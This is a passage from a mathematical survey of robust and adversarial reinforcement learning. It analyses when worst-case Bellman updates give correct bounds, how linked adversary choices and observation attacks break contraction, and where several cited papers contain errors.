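Now the loss is at most the gap of the chosen policy. If the search for attacks misses a fatal weakness in a policy, that policy's upper bound stays high, and selection tends to favor such policies. A lower bound also guarantees that the chosen policy's true value is at least $\hat V(\hat\pi)$.

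Liang and colleagues build the lower bound into training. Their objective combines the ordinary reward with the estimated worst-case action values and a penalty on policies that respond differently to nearby observations. They describe the method as increasing the worst-case value by improving its lower bound. The theory does not guarantee this, though it is a reasonable hope. A policy's bound can rise because the policy becomes more robust or because it becomes easier to bound. In the example, switching from the first policy to the second raises the bound from 0 to 3 but lowers the true value from 5 to 3. Liang and colleagues suggest improving the method with tighter bounds on the network's outputs, and the inequality for lower bounds supports this, provided that the bound becomes tighter for the best policies.

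The penalty tends to shrink the attack set itself. Liang and colleagues weight it by the difference between the highest and lowest action values in each state, computed without interference, so training protects the states where the choice of action matters most. With worst-case action values, this difference would be an upper bound on $\delta(s)$, whatever the larger set contained. The two versions can differ greatly. In the example with action $b$, the values without interference differ by at most 1 in the first state, while the worst-case values range from 0.9 to 5.5.

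### The direction of numerical errors

A lower bound can also fail because the computation stops after finitely many updates. The proof shows that the limit $\hat V$ is at most the true value, but the last estimate may be above $\hat V$ and could therefore exceed the true value.

Starting low avoids this problem. Write $\hat T$ now for the same update on state values. If a guess satisfies $v^k\le\hat V$, then monotonicity gives

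$$v^{k+1}=\hat Tv^k\le\hat T\hat V=\hat V\le V_{\mathrm{adv}},$$

so every later guess is also a valid lower bound. A safe start is $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible reward, because no attack can push the value below that. From this start the guesses never decrease, and one can stop at any time. The guesses from zero in the running example approach 5 from below in this way.

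When the updates start from 20, every guess is above the true value of 5. Over-approximating the attack set does not fix this. With all three actions in the set, the guesses are $20\times0.9^k$, which first fall below 5 at the 14th update, but someone who does not know the true value cannot tell when this has happened. Subtracting the stopping rule's error bound, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the last change, from the guess solves the problem. Li and colleagues do something similar when they widen their computed range by the error tolerance on both sides.

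Policy iteration for the adversary approaches the limit from above. If it stops early, the result is an upper bound on $\hat V$ and may also exceed the true value.

Computing the minimum inexactly within an update also introduces error. With continuous actions, finding the minimum over the attack set is an optimisation problem, which Liang and colleagues solve approximately with 50 steps of gradient descent on the action's estimated value. They report that this gives a good solution with little computation. But any action the search returns has a value at or above the true minimum, so any remaining error makes the update too high. If the search misses the minimum by at most $e$ each time, the resulting state values can be too high by up to $e/(1-\gamma)$. In the running example, a search over all three actions that always stopped at $a_1$ would give 10, twice the true value, even though the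 set is an over-approximation.

To keep the guarantee, each update has to err downwards. Suppose that the computed update $S$ satisfies $Sv\le\hat Tv$ for every guess $v$, for instance because it replaces the minimum with a proven lower bound on it. If $v^k\le\hat V$, then

$$Sv^k\le\hat Tv^k\le\hat V,$$

and the next guess is valid again. This works even if $S$ is neither monotone nor a contraction, although the guesses may then fail to converge. Liang and colleagues have no such protection, because they train a neural network to match the updated values as closely as possible on average, and its errors can go either way. The lower bound therefore holds for the exact fixed point of their operator, and the network's output is an estimate of it.

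## Counterexamples in which the adversary's choices are linked

In the last section, the limit was wrong because the attack set contained the wrong actions. The limit can also be wrong when the set contains exactly the right actions in every state, if using one action rules out another in a different state or at a later time. The updates don't account for such links, so the limit may describe an attack that no allowed adversary could carry out.

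A linked set and its s-rectangular extension allow the same transitions out of each state, so they give the same Bellman operator. The operator's fixed point is the exact worst-case value for the extension but only a lower bound for the linked set. If the linked set is convex, the equivalence theorem implies that this bound is too low for at least some rewards.

### One unknown probability shared by two states

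A process moves from a starting state to state $A$ or state $B$ with equal probability. It then reaches a prize state with probability $p$ from $A$ and $1-p$ from $B$. Otherwise it goes to an end state, where all rewards are 0. The prize state gives a reward of 1 and then leads to the end state. The decision-maker has no choices, and the adversary picks a single $p$ between 0 and 1.

Any prize arrives two steps after the start, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the expected reward is

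$$0.9^2\Big[\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12\,(1-p)\Big]=0.405.$$

This is the same for every $p$, so the adversary can do no harm. But the updates converge to 0 because the minimum is 0 in both $A$ (at $p=0$) and $B$ (at $p=1$), and the update for the starting state averages these two minima.

The one-step sets are exact here, because the probability of reaching the prize from $A$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and so can the probability from $B$. The worst-case values of zero at $A$ and $B$ are also correct for a process that starts in either state. The error appears only at the starting state, where the update combines two worst cases that cannot occur together.

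Suppose instead that $A$ and $B$ both led to the prize with the same probability $p$. Their worst-case values would still be 0 and the one-step sets would be unchanged, but the worst-case value of the starting state would be 0 instead of 0.405. Therefore, no update that works backwards from the worst-case values of $A$ and $B$ can be right in both cases.

The adversary's choices in different states are often linked. Grand-Clément and colleagues give the example of a set that limits the sum of all the errors in the transition table. The Bellman updates let the adversary use the full error limit in every state.

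Links can also make the robust operator choose the wrong policy. In an example from Grand-Clément, the process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and only the first reward counts. In the first state, the best action has an expected reward of $1-p$. In the second, the decision-maker can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble with an expected reward of $2p-1$. The robust operator considers the second state alone, where $p=0$ would make the gamble lose 1, so it plays safe. The adversary then sets $p=1$, and the expected reward is 0. Gambling half the time gives

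$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

for every $p$, because the gamble pays off exactly when the first state does badly. It works as insurance. Someone who knew that the process would start in the second state should never gamble, so the best policy depends on the starting distribution.

### A limited number of attacks

The adversary's choices can also be linked across time. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 at every step and the adversary can cancel only one reward. Without interference, the policy's value is 10. Cancelling the reward at step $t$ lowers this value by $0.9^t$, so the adversary should cancel the first one, and the true worst-case value is 9.

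The process has one state, in which the adversary can either cancel the reward or leave it alone. The update is therefore $v\leftarrow\min(1+0.9v,\;0.9v)$, and $v$ converges to 0. This update lets the adversary cancel the reward at every step because the state does not record that the attack has already happened.

The remedy is to add that record to the state. Let $V_k$ be the worst-case value when the adversary has $k$ attacks left. Then

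$$V_0=1+0.9V_0,\qquad V_k=\min\big(1+0.9V_k,\;0.9V_{k-1}\big).$$

The first equation gives $V_0=10$, and the second then gives $V_1=9$, the true worst case. In general $V_k=10\times0.9^k$, which is 8.1 for two attacks, 5.90 for five and 1.22 for twenty. As the number of attacks grows without bound, these values tend to 0, which is the fixed point without the record.

This state augmentation works because the adversary's options now depend only on the current augmented state. Using an attack moves the process to a state with fewer options, so the adversary can again choose separately in each state, as the exactness proof requires. The drawback is that the augmented process needs $k+1$ copies of the original.

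Grand-Clément describes a general version of this problem, called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", in which the transitions may depart from a known table at most $k$ times. The model assumes that the decision-maker knows how many departures have occurred. Grand-Clément questions this because a decision-maker who sees only the next state usually cannot tell which probabilities produced it. The assumption matters when searching for the best policy, because the robust operator on the augmented states may assign a different action to each count, and a decision-maker who cannot see the count could not follow such a policy. It does not matter when evaluating a fixed policy that ignores the count, since only the adversary needs to track it.

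### Perturbations that depend on the previous one

A drifting sensor, or an attacker trying to avoid notice, may be able to change a false reading only gradually. Suppose a process alternates between states $L$ and $R$, and the policy earns 1 per step. A sensor error of 0.5 or more makes the policy lose the reward in $L$, and an error of $-0.5$ or less makes it lose the reward in $R$. If the adversary can choose any error from $-1$ to 1 at every step, it cancels every reward.

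Now suppose the error can start at any value but can change by at most 0.4 between steps. Going from 0.5 to $-0.5$ takes a change of 1, so the adversary can't cancel two rewards in a row. Its best attack from $L$ is to hold the error at 0.5 and cancel every second reward, beginning with the first. The worst-case value is $0.9/(1-0.81)\approx4.74$, but updates that ignore the limit still give 0.

To restore the right answer, the state must include the previous error $x$. With $s'$ as the other of the two states,

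$$V(s,x)=\min_{|y|\le1,\;|y-x|\le0.4}\big[r(s,y)+0.9\,V(s',y)\big].$$

The convergence proof still applies, since the rewards are bounded.

#### The temporally coupled method

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, train agents to withstand attacks of this kind. Their agents must keep a total safety cost below a threshold, so the quantity of interest is the highest cost that an attacker can force. If $x_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, their coupling rule is

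$$\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|\le b_t,\qquad b_t=b_{t-1}+\alpha\|x_{t-1}\|,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The attacker's options at each step thus depend on the previous perturbation and on the allowance $b_t$. An exact calculation would need both in the state.

The method includes neither. Its cost estimate $Q(s,a)$ depends only on the true state and the action, and its attack set contains every action that an observation within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the state can produce. The operator is therefore the one from Liang and colleagues, with costs in place of rewards. Its fixed point is the worst-case cost under attacks of size at most $\epsilon$ when the attacker can choose freely at every step. Xu and colleagues define the worst-case cost in terms of coupled attacks and claim that the fixed point equals it, but their proof assumes that a coupled attacker can always force the worst action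 in the attack set. The example with $L$ and $R$ shows that it sometimes cannot. For coupled attacks of size at most $\epsilon$, the fixed point is an upper bound on the cost, so it is safe to use as a constraint but not exact.

The gap may be modest under this rule, because the allowance never shrinks and grows after every nonzero perturbation. Once $b_t$ reaches $2\epsilon$, the attacker can move between any two perturbations of size at most $\epsilon$ in one step, and the link has no further effect. With $\epsilon=1$, $\alpha=0.5$, and both the first allowance and the first perturbation equal to 0.1, an attacker who increases the perturbation as fast as possible reaches this threshold in six steps. Any error in the fixed point then comes from the steps before the threshold, although those steps can have lasting effects.

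The growing allowance could also cause the opposite error, a fixed point below the true worst-case cost. In the appendix, Xu and colleagues describe a search for attacks within distance $b_t$, rather than $\epsilon$, of the true state. If attackers have that range, the attack set omits some of their options once $b_t$ exceeds $\epsilon$.

The paper also defines its operator with a maximum over the attack set, which is right for costs, but uses a minimum in the training loss and the contraction proof. If an attacker could choose a cost of 0 or 1 at every step, with $\gamma=0.9$, the maximum would give a worst-case cost of 10 and the minimum would give 0. Liang and colleagues correctly use a minimum because they work with rewards, so this may be a mistake made in adapting their formulas. Both versions are contractions, so convergence during training would not reveal the mistake.

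#### Policies with memory

When the policy remembers earlier readings, the state must include its memory $h$. If the policy takes action $\pi(\tilde s,h)$ after observing $\tilde s$ and updates its memory to $m(\tilde s,h)$, the worst-case value satisfies

$$V(s,h)=\min_{\tilde s}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s',h')\Big],\qquad a=\pi(\tilde s,h),\quad h'=m(\tilde s,h).$$

The minimum is over false readings because a set of actions no longer describes everything the adversary can do. For example, under the earlier policy that responds to the sum of its last two readings, false readings of 0.5 and 1 both produce $a_2$ after a true reading of 0, but only the reading of 1 lets the adversary force $a_3$ at the next step.

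Omitting the memory can make the limit too high, as it did for that policy, but ignoring a restriction on the adversary can only make the limit too low.

### Choosing once or at every step

Whether a link matters depends on when the adversary chooses. Iyengar showed that timing makes no difference to a stationary policy when the set is sa-rectangular. Timing can make a large difference when the set is linked. Grand-Clément classifies adversaries that choose a new table at every step by what they know when they choose.

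In the prize example, only one transition is uncertain, so the only question is whether the adversary picks $p$ before or after learning that the process is in $A$ or $B$. A second example, also from Grand-Clément, separates a single choice from repeated ones. A process with two states earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. At each step, the next state is the first one with probability $p$, wherever the process is now, and it starts in the first state. If the adversary picks $p$ once and $\gamma=0.9$, the expected reward is

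$$p+9\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big].$$

The minimum is about 4.99, at $p\approx0.47$. An adversary that can change $p$ alternates it between 0 and 1, which makes the process move at every step, so the policy receives no reward. The adversary does not need to observe the state, because its own choices determine it.

| When the adversary picks $p$ | Worst-case value, prize example | Worst-case value, two-state example |
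|---|---|---|
| Once, before the start | 0.405 | 4.99 |
| At every step, before seeing the current state | 0.405 | 0 |
| At every step, after seeing the current state | 0 | 0 |

The last row always equals the fixed point. Grand-Clément proves that for any compact set, an adversary that chooses after seeing the current state can do exactly as much damage to a stationary policy as one that picks a single table from the s-rectangular extension. At each step, only the transitions out of the current state matter, so the adversary can pick a table that is worst for that state and ignore its effect on the others, because it will choose again in the next state. If the adversary also sees the action before choosing, the same result holds with the sa-rectangular extension.

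The fixed point is therefore too pessimistic only for adversaries that must commit in advance. Estimation error acts as such an adversary, since the true probabilities do not change in response to the process. An observation attacker usually belongs in the last row, because it sees the true state before it falsifies the reading.

### Why linked sets are hard

State augmentation can also handle an adversary that picks a table only once, at the start, by recording the choice in the state. This gives the right answer, 0.405 in the prize example, but requires a copy of the process for every table in the set. If 20 transition probabilities can each be high or low, and a constraint rules out a few of the combinations, there are close to a million copies.

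No efficient method is likely to work for all linked sets. Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from work by Joel Goh and coauthors, that evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard in general. The proof shows that a method for evaluating policies exactly could also be used to solve the Hamiltonian-cycle problem, which asks whether a network of one-way roads between $n$ towns has a route that visits every town once and returns to the start.

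Each town is a state, with a reward of 1 in the starting town $s_0$ and 0 elsewhere. The decision-maker has no choices. The adversary picks the probabilities of moving along the roads. For every town, the probabilities of moving out must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of moving into it from all the towns. The second condition links the states, because raising the probability of moving into a town from one town requires lowering it from another.

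Let $\tau$ be the number of steps until the process first returns to $s_0$. Each return starts the process afresh, so its value is

$$1+\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]+\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]}.$$

The adversary wants to stay away from $s_0$ for as long as possible. Because of the condition on incoming probabilities, the process spends equal time, in the long run, in every town it can reach from $s_0$. The average return time is the number of those towns, which is at most $n$. Since $\gamma^\tau$ is a convex function of $\tau$, Jensen's inequality gives

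$$\mathbb E[\gamma^\tau]\ge\gamma^{\mathbb E[\tau]}\ge\gamma^n.$$

The value is therefore at least $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and it equals this bound only if every return takes exactly $n$ steps.

If the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, the adversary can follow it and attain the bound. Conversely, suppose that some table attains the bound. By a theorem of Birkhoff, a table that satisfies the condition is a mixture of tables that send each town to a single next town, with no two towns going to the same one. Starting from $s_0$, any table in the mixture traces a cycle, and the process follows that cycle with positive probability. If the cycle were shorter than $n$, the process would sometimes return to $s_0$ in fewer than $n$ steps, and the original table would not attain the bound. So the cycle visits all $n$ towns and is Hamiltonian. Deciding whether the worst-case value is at most $1/(1-\gamma^n)$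 therefore decides whether the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

Only the links make this problem difficult. Without the condition on incoming probabilities, the set would be rectangular with flat faces, and Pérez's result would allow evaluation in polynomial time. Value iteration on the linked set still converges at the same rate, but to the wrong value. For four towns with roads in both directions between every pair, the true worst-case value at $\gamma=0.9$ is $1/(1-0.9^4)\approx2.91$, but the fixed point is 1 because the updates allow the adversary to leave $s_0$ and then move back and forth between two other towns forever.

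### Linked sets that remain solvable

The general problem is hard, but particular kinds of links may still allow efficient methods. In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018) study linked sets whose rows mix a few shared distributions $w_i$, which they call factors. They have in mind medical decisions, where the same genetic or demographic factors may affect how a patient's health develops whatever the patient's current condition, so errors in different rows of the table should be related.

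Any uncertainty set fits this form if each row counts as its own factor, so the form alone cannot make the problem easier. Goyal and Grand-Clément add the condition that the adversary picks each factor independently of the others, which they call r-rectangularity, where $r$ is the number of factors. An sa-rectangular set is the special case with one factor for each state-action pair. They also assume that rewards do not depend on the next state. Under these conditions, they give an efficient algorithm for finding an optimal policy and prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists.

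Grand-Clément gives a short explanation using state augmentation, which splits each step in two. From state $s$ under action $a$, the process moves to an intermediate state $i$ with known probability $u_i(s,a)$, then to the next state $s'$ with probability $w_i(s')$. Only the second move is uncertain, and the adversary picks each $w_i$ separately, so the enlarged model is sa-rectangular. Since each original step now takes two, the discount factor becomes $\sqrt\gamma$, or about 0.949 when $\gamma=0.9$. This augmentation adds only $r$ states, rather than a copy of the whole process for every table.

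The construction relies on the assumption about rewards. A reward that depended on $s$, $a$ and $s'$ would have to be given when the process leaves the intermediate state, which does not record $s$ and $a$. Adding $s$ and $a$ to that state would let the adversary choose a different $w_i$ for each pair, so its choices would no longer be linked.

Without this assumption, even a single shared factor makes evaluation NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof, which he credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with finding, uses the problem of finding the largest clique in a network, meaning the largest group of points that are all joined to one another. The adversary picks one distribution, and the next point is drawn from it whatever the current state. A move between joined points gives a reward of 0, and any other move, including staying put, gives 1. The adversary's best choice is to spread the probability evenly over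 a largest clique. If that clique has $m$ points, two successive draws coincide with probability $1/m$, and with $\gamma=1/2$ and no reward at the first step, the worst-case value is $1/m$.

Approximation avoids the difficulty of exact evaluation for many rectangular sets, but not here. In a network with $n$ points, the values for two different clique sizes differ by more than $1/n^2$, so an estimate accurate to within $1/(2n^2)$ would be enough to determine the size of the largest clique.

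Factor-based sets are solvable because their links never force the adversary to trade off one state against another. If $A$ and $B$ in the prize example shared one factor, $p=0$ would be worst for both, so the link would not weaken the adversary. Because the example instead uses $p$ in one state and $1-p$ in the other, no single value of $p$ is worst for both.

Grand-Clément and colleagues generalize this into a test for rewards that do not depend on the next state. The fixed point is exact for all such rewards if and only if, for every policy and every value function, a single table gives the lowest expected next value in every state. Two further kinds of set meet this condition. In one, the adversary also picks the mixing weights, independently for each state-action pair. In the other, some states have separate uncertainty, while the rest share factors.

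Goyal and Grand-Clément present factor-based sets as less conservative than s-rectangular ones, and they report better computational results on two models. The improvement must come from differences in the transitions that the compared sets allow in individual states, because dropping the links between the adversary's choices leaves the worst-case value unchanged.

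## Counterexamples in which the update is not a contraction

If the adversary's choices are linked, the updates still converge, but their limit can be wrong. The updates can fail to converge if the adversary's action set depends on the current value estimate, if an approximation step follows each update, or if there is no discounting.

### Attack sets that depend on the values

So far the policy has stayed the same while the updates evaluated it. In Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values from experience, the policy depends on the values. It is greedy, meaning that in each state it takes the action with the highest current value. Write $g_Q(s)$ for that action. An adversary that shows $\tilde s$ in place of $s'$ makes the policy take $g_Q(\tilde s)$, so the update becomes

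$$(T_{\mathrm{gr}}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\min_{\tilde s\text{ within }\epsilon\text{ of }s'}Q\big(s',g_Q(\tilde s)\big).$$

The guess $Q$ now gives the value of each action and also determines which actions the adversary can force. The fact about minima that made the earlier operators contract accounts only for $Q$'s effect on the values.

Suppose that in state $X$ going left has value 10 and going right has value 0, and that the adversary can disguise $X$ as a nearby state $Y$, where left has value 5.01 and right has value 5.00. The greedy policy goes left in both states, so the attack set at $X$ contains only left and the minimum value there is 10. If the value of right at $Y$ rises by 0.02, to 5.02, the greedy action at $Y$ becomes right, the adversary can force right at $X$, and the minimum at $X$ drops to 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, the updated value of any action that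 leads to $X$ falls by 9.

Two guesses that were 0.02 apart are now 9 apart, 450 times as far. If the two values at $Y$ were closer together, a smaller change would have the same effect, so the ratio has no upper limit. The update is discontinuous, and in a finite model an operator that contracts in any norm must be continuous, so changing the norm would not make the update a contraction.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, prove that this operator is not a contraction. In their counterexample, the states form an interval and the two guesses vary continuously from state to state. The guesses differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere, but in a narrow band of observations $a_1$ is the best action under one guess and $a_2$ under the other. The printed proof mistakenly places the next state at $-\epsilon/2$. The adversary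 can then also reach observations at which $a_2$ is best under both guesses, so the two updates give the same result. Moving the next state to $-5\epsilon/8$ puts those observations out of reach and repairs the proof.

### Updates that cycle or settle on a bad policy

An operator that is not a contraction may have no fixed point. In the following example, $\gamma=0.9$ and the adversary can show $X$ as $Y$ and $Y$ as $X$.

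| True state | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ | reward 10, then the process ends | reward 5.5, then the process ends |
| $Y$ | reward 5, then the process ends | no reward, then move to $X$ |

The greedy action at $X$ is always left. At $Y$ it depends on the worst-case value of $X$. If the policy goes left at $Y$, the adversary cannot force right at $X$, so $X$ is worth 10 and going right at $Y$ is worth 9. Going left at $Y$ is worth only 5, so the greedy action there switches to right. The adversary can then force right at $X$, which lowers the value of $X$ to 5.5 and the value of going right at $Y$ to 4.95. This is less than 5, so the greedy action switches back to left. The computed value of going right at $Y$ alternates between 9 and 4.95 forever.

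Updates that converge can still lead to a bad policy. In a modified version of the example, right at $X$ gives 0, while at $Y$ left gives 1 and right gives 2, and both actions lead to $X$. Right is now always the greedy action at $Y$, so the adversary can always force right at $X$. The updates converge to worst-case values of 0 for $X$ and 1 for $Y$, but a policy that always goes left has a worst-case value of 10 from either state. Going right at $Y$ gains the greedy policy 1 but exposes it to a loss of 10 at $X$.

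Finding the best policy is harder than finding the worst attack on a fixed policy, because the action chosen at observation $Y$ also applies in every other state that the adversary can disguise as $Y$.

The second example also contradicts a claim in the paper, at least for stationary policies. Li and colleagues state that if optimal worst-case action values exist, they are a fixed point of the operator. Always going left is the best stationary policy from both states, and its action values at $Y$ are 10 for left and 11 for right. Right is therefore greedy at $Y$, and the update lowers these values to 1 and 2. The proof assumes that the best policy is greedy in its own worst-case action values.

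### When no stationary policy is best from every state

In an ordinary MDP, one stationary policy is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues show that this can fail under observation attacks, using the three-state environment mentioned earlier. The states $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ form a circle, and the policy can stay or move to the next state. Moving out of $S_1$ gives a reward of 1, as does staying in $S_2$ or $S_3$. Everything else gives 0. The adversary can show any state as any other, and $\gamma=0.99$. (The transition table printed in the paper's appendix does not match its stated values, but this description does.)

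| Policy | Worst case from $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Move with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move with probability 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The first three rows come from the paper, and the last follows from the same equations. None of these policies responds to its observations, so the adversary cannot affect them.

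A policy that was best from every state would have to earn 100 from $S_2$ and $S_3$, which requires staying there at every step. If it ever moved when it observed $S_1$, the adversary could show it $S_1$ while it was in $S_2$ or $S_3$ and reduce its reward. The policy would therefore have to stay whatever it observed, so it would earn nothing from $S_1$, where other policies earn 50 or more.

The first two-state example has the same property. Always going left earns 10 from $X$ and 5 from $Y$. Going right with probability 0.49 on either observation earns about 5.99 from $Y$ but only 7.8 from $X$.

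For a given starting state, a finite model has a best stationary policy. A policy's worst-case value is the minimum over finitely many attack rules, and the value under each rule varies continuously with the policy's probabilities, so some policy attains the maximum. But a Bellman update improves each state separately, regardless of where the process starts, so it cannot trade off the value from one starting state against the value from another.

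Zhang and colleagues therefore bound the damage to a given policy instead. They show that an attack can lower its value by at most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|r|\cdot D,$$

where $D$ is the largest total variation distance (half the $L_1$ distance) between the policy's action probabilities at a state and at an allowed false observation. This motivates training policies to respond similarly to nearby observations. As a numerical guarantee it is weak. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, and $D=0.01$, it allows a loss of about 198, although no value can exceed 100.

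### Pessimistic Q-learning

A policy can also allow for the attack when it chooses an action. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, make the agent consider every true state that could lie behind an observation $\tilde s$ and take the action whose lowest value over those states is highest:

$$\pi(\tilde s)=\arg\max_a\;\min_{\bar s\text{ within }\epsilon\text{ of }\tilde s}Q(\bar s,a).$$

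The algorithm then finds the false observation that harms this policy most, and uses the resulting action value in the next update. This rule works in the example where the greedy policy ended up with values of 0 and 1. Going right is worth 0 if the true state is $X$, while going left is worth at least 1 in both states, so the agent always goes left.

But the attack set still depends on the values, and in the first two-state example the updates still cycle. When $X$ is worth 10, the lowest value of right is 5.5 and the lowest value of left is 5, so the agent goes right on both observations. That reduces $X$ to 5.5 and the value of right at $Y$ to 4.95, and the agent goes back to choosing left. With a small learning rate, the estimate for right at $Y$ would instead stay close to 5 while the policy kept switching.

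Sun and Zheng aim for an approximate solution and analyse how much performance the agent loses by being pessimistic. It loses performance partly because it may prepare for a state up to $2\epsilon$ from the true one, since the observation can be $\epsilon$ from the truth and the imagined state another $\epsilon$ from the observation. To reduce this loss, the agent keeps a list of possible true states and removes those it could not have reached from the previous list. The policy then has memory, so an exact worst-case calculation would have to include the list in the state. Sun and Zheng leave open how an attacker might manipulate the list.

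### The consistency assumption

Li and colleagues rule out the conflict between states with a consistency assumption. Let $Q^*$ be the optimal action values without interference. The assumption requires every state to have the same optimal actions under $Q^*$ as every observation within $\epsilon$ of it. If each state has a single optimal action, the adversary then cannot change the action the optimal policy takes, so $Q^*$ is a fixed point of the operator and the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack.

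The theorem is correct, but the assumption is very strong. If the states form a connected region, the assumption implies that the same actions are optimal everywhere, because any state can be reached from any other in steps shorter than $\epsilon$, and the optimal actions don't change at any step. The assumption is more plausible for states that are clearly separate, such as distinct screens in a video game.

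Li and colleagues prove that every exceptional state lies within $\epsilon$ of a tie between optimal actions or of a discontinuity in $Q^*$. They argue that these states are rare, with total volume around $\epsilon^d$ in $d$ dimensions. This estimate holds if the ties and discontinuities are isolated points. More often, two regions with different optimal actions meet along a boundary, and the exceptional states form a strip about $2\epsilon$ wide. If a straight boundary crosses a unit square and $\epsilon=0.01$, the strip covers 2% of the area, compared with the 0.01% given by $\epsilon^2$. Even a thin strip can matter a great deal if the process spends much of its time there, as a car does when it steers left or right to stay in the middle of a lane.

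*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same authors, instead restricts the adversary to showing observations that have the same optimal actions as the true state. The ordinary optimal policy is again the most robust one, but largely because this restriction rules out the attacks that would hurt it.

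#### How far the updates can stray

The later paper also bounds the error of repeated updates when rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state:

$$\|Q_k-Q^*\|\le\gamma^k\big(\|Q_0-Q^*\|+D_0\big)+\frac{2\gamma\epsilon L}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $D_0$ measures how much the initial guess varies within distance $\epsilon$, and $L$ limits how fast later guesses can change from state to state. Only the first term vanishes as $k$ grows.

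The second term arises because each action's value changes by at most $L\epsilon$ within distance $\epsilon$. An action that is best at the false observation is therefore at most $2L\epsilon$ worse than the best action at the true state. The attacked update differs from the ordinary optimal update by at most $2\gamma L\epsilon$, and since the ordinary update is a contraction, these errors add up to at most $2\gamma L\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The argument does not depend on the restriction on the adversary, so in a smooth environment the bound also holds for unrestricted attacks of size $\epsilon$.

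The bound keeps the updates near $Q^*$ but doesn't guarantee that they converge, since they could keep cycling within that distance. It can also be very loose. If rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, the initial guess is zero, and the reward and the transition distribution (measured in $L_1$ distance) each change by at most 1 per unit of distance between states, then $L=10$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and $L=100$ at $\gamma=0.99$. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the second term of the bound is 1.8 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 198 at $\gamma=0.99$, where no two values can differ by more than 200.

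#### Average error and largest error

A learned value function that is accurate on average can still be easy to attack. Li and colleagues construct an MDP in which an estimate can be arbitrarily close to $Q^*$ in an averaged norm, with a greedy policy that errs in only a small fraction of states, yet the adversary can force a suboptimal action from almost any state. This is possible because the states where the policy errs can form many narrow bands, so that nearly every state is within $\epsilon$ of one.

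If the largest error over all states is at most a small $\delta$, the vulnerable states in the same MDP have a total size of only $2\epsilon$ plus a term proportional to $\delta$. Li and colleagues therefore train networks to reduce an approximation of the largest Bellman error rather than the average. The Bellman error is the difference between a guess and its update. This training makes the greedy policy less vulnerable, but it does not make the attacked operator a contraction.

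### Projection onto features

The way the values are stored can also prevent convergence, even when the attack set does not. When a model has too many states for a table, a common approach is to describe each state by a few numbers, called features, and approximate its value as a weighted sum of them. A Bellman update usually produces values that no longer have this form, so the algorithm then projects them, replacing them with the weighted sum of features that is closest in squared error.

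The Bellman update shrinks the largest difference between two value functions over all states, but projection is guaranteed only not to increase a weighted average of their squared differences. Projection can increase the largest difference by more than the update reduced it.

One example has two states and no rewards, so the true worst-case value is 0. A single feature equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so the approximate values are $w$ and $2w$. From either state, the process moves to the second state with probability $q$ and to the first otherwise. The data come from a process with $q=0.5$, which visits both states equally often, and the adversary may choose any $q$ from 0.5 to 1.

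Start with $w=-1$, so the values are $-1$ and $-2$. The adversary picks $q=1$ to reach the lower one, and with $\gamma=0.9$ the update gives $-1.8$ in both states. The largest absolute value has fallen from 2 to 1.8, as the contraction guarantees. But the closest pair of the form $(w,2w)$ has

$$w=\frac{1\times(-1.8)+2\times(-1.8)}{1^2+2^2}=-1.08,$$

which gives values of $-1.08$ and $-2.16$. Each further round multiplies $w$ by 1.08 again, so the estimates go to minus infinity. Without the adversary, $q$ stays at 0.5, the factor is 0.81, and the estimates converge to 0.

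Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that prevents this. Let $\hat P$ be the transition probabilities of the process that generates the data, and weight each state by how often that process visits it. The condition is that some $\beta<1$ satisfies

$$\gamma P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\le\beta\,\hat P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))$$

for every table $P$ in the uncertainty set and all states $s$ and $s'$. To see why it is enough, take two guesses $u$ and $v$. As in the ordinary contraction proof, their updates in state $s$ differ by at most $\gamma$ times the average of $|u-v|$ under some allowed table. By the condition, this is at most $\beta$ times the average under $\hat P$. Averaging under $\hat P$ does not increase the weighted squared distance, and neither does projection, so the two steps together are a contraction with factor $\beta$.

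Under this condition, the adversary can make a transition at most $1/\gamma$ times as likely as it is in the data, which is only about 11% more likely at $\gamma=0.9$ and 1% at $\gamma=0.99$. It cannot use transitions that never occur in the data. In the two-state example, the condition requires $q$ to stay below about 0.556, but the updates diverge only once $q$ can exceed about 0.852, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary for that set of features.

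The condition does not apply to transitions to a terminal state, where the process ends. This helps in problems such as deciding when to exercise a financial option, which Tamar and colleagues use as their test case. They show that if the condition fails in just one other state, the updates may diverge, even when that state's value is stored exactly. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) uses a similar condition on the discount factor and says that it "might appear artificially restrictive".

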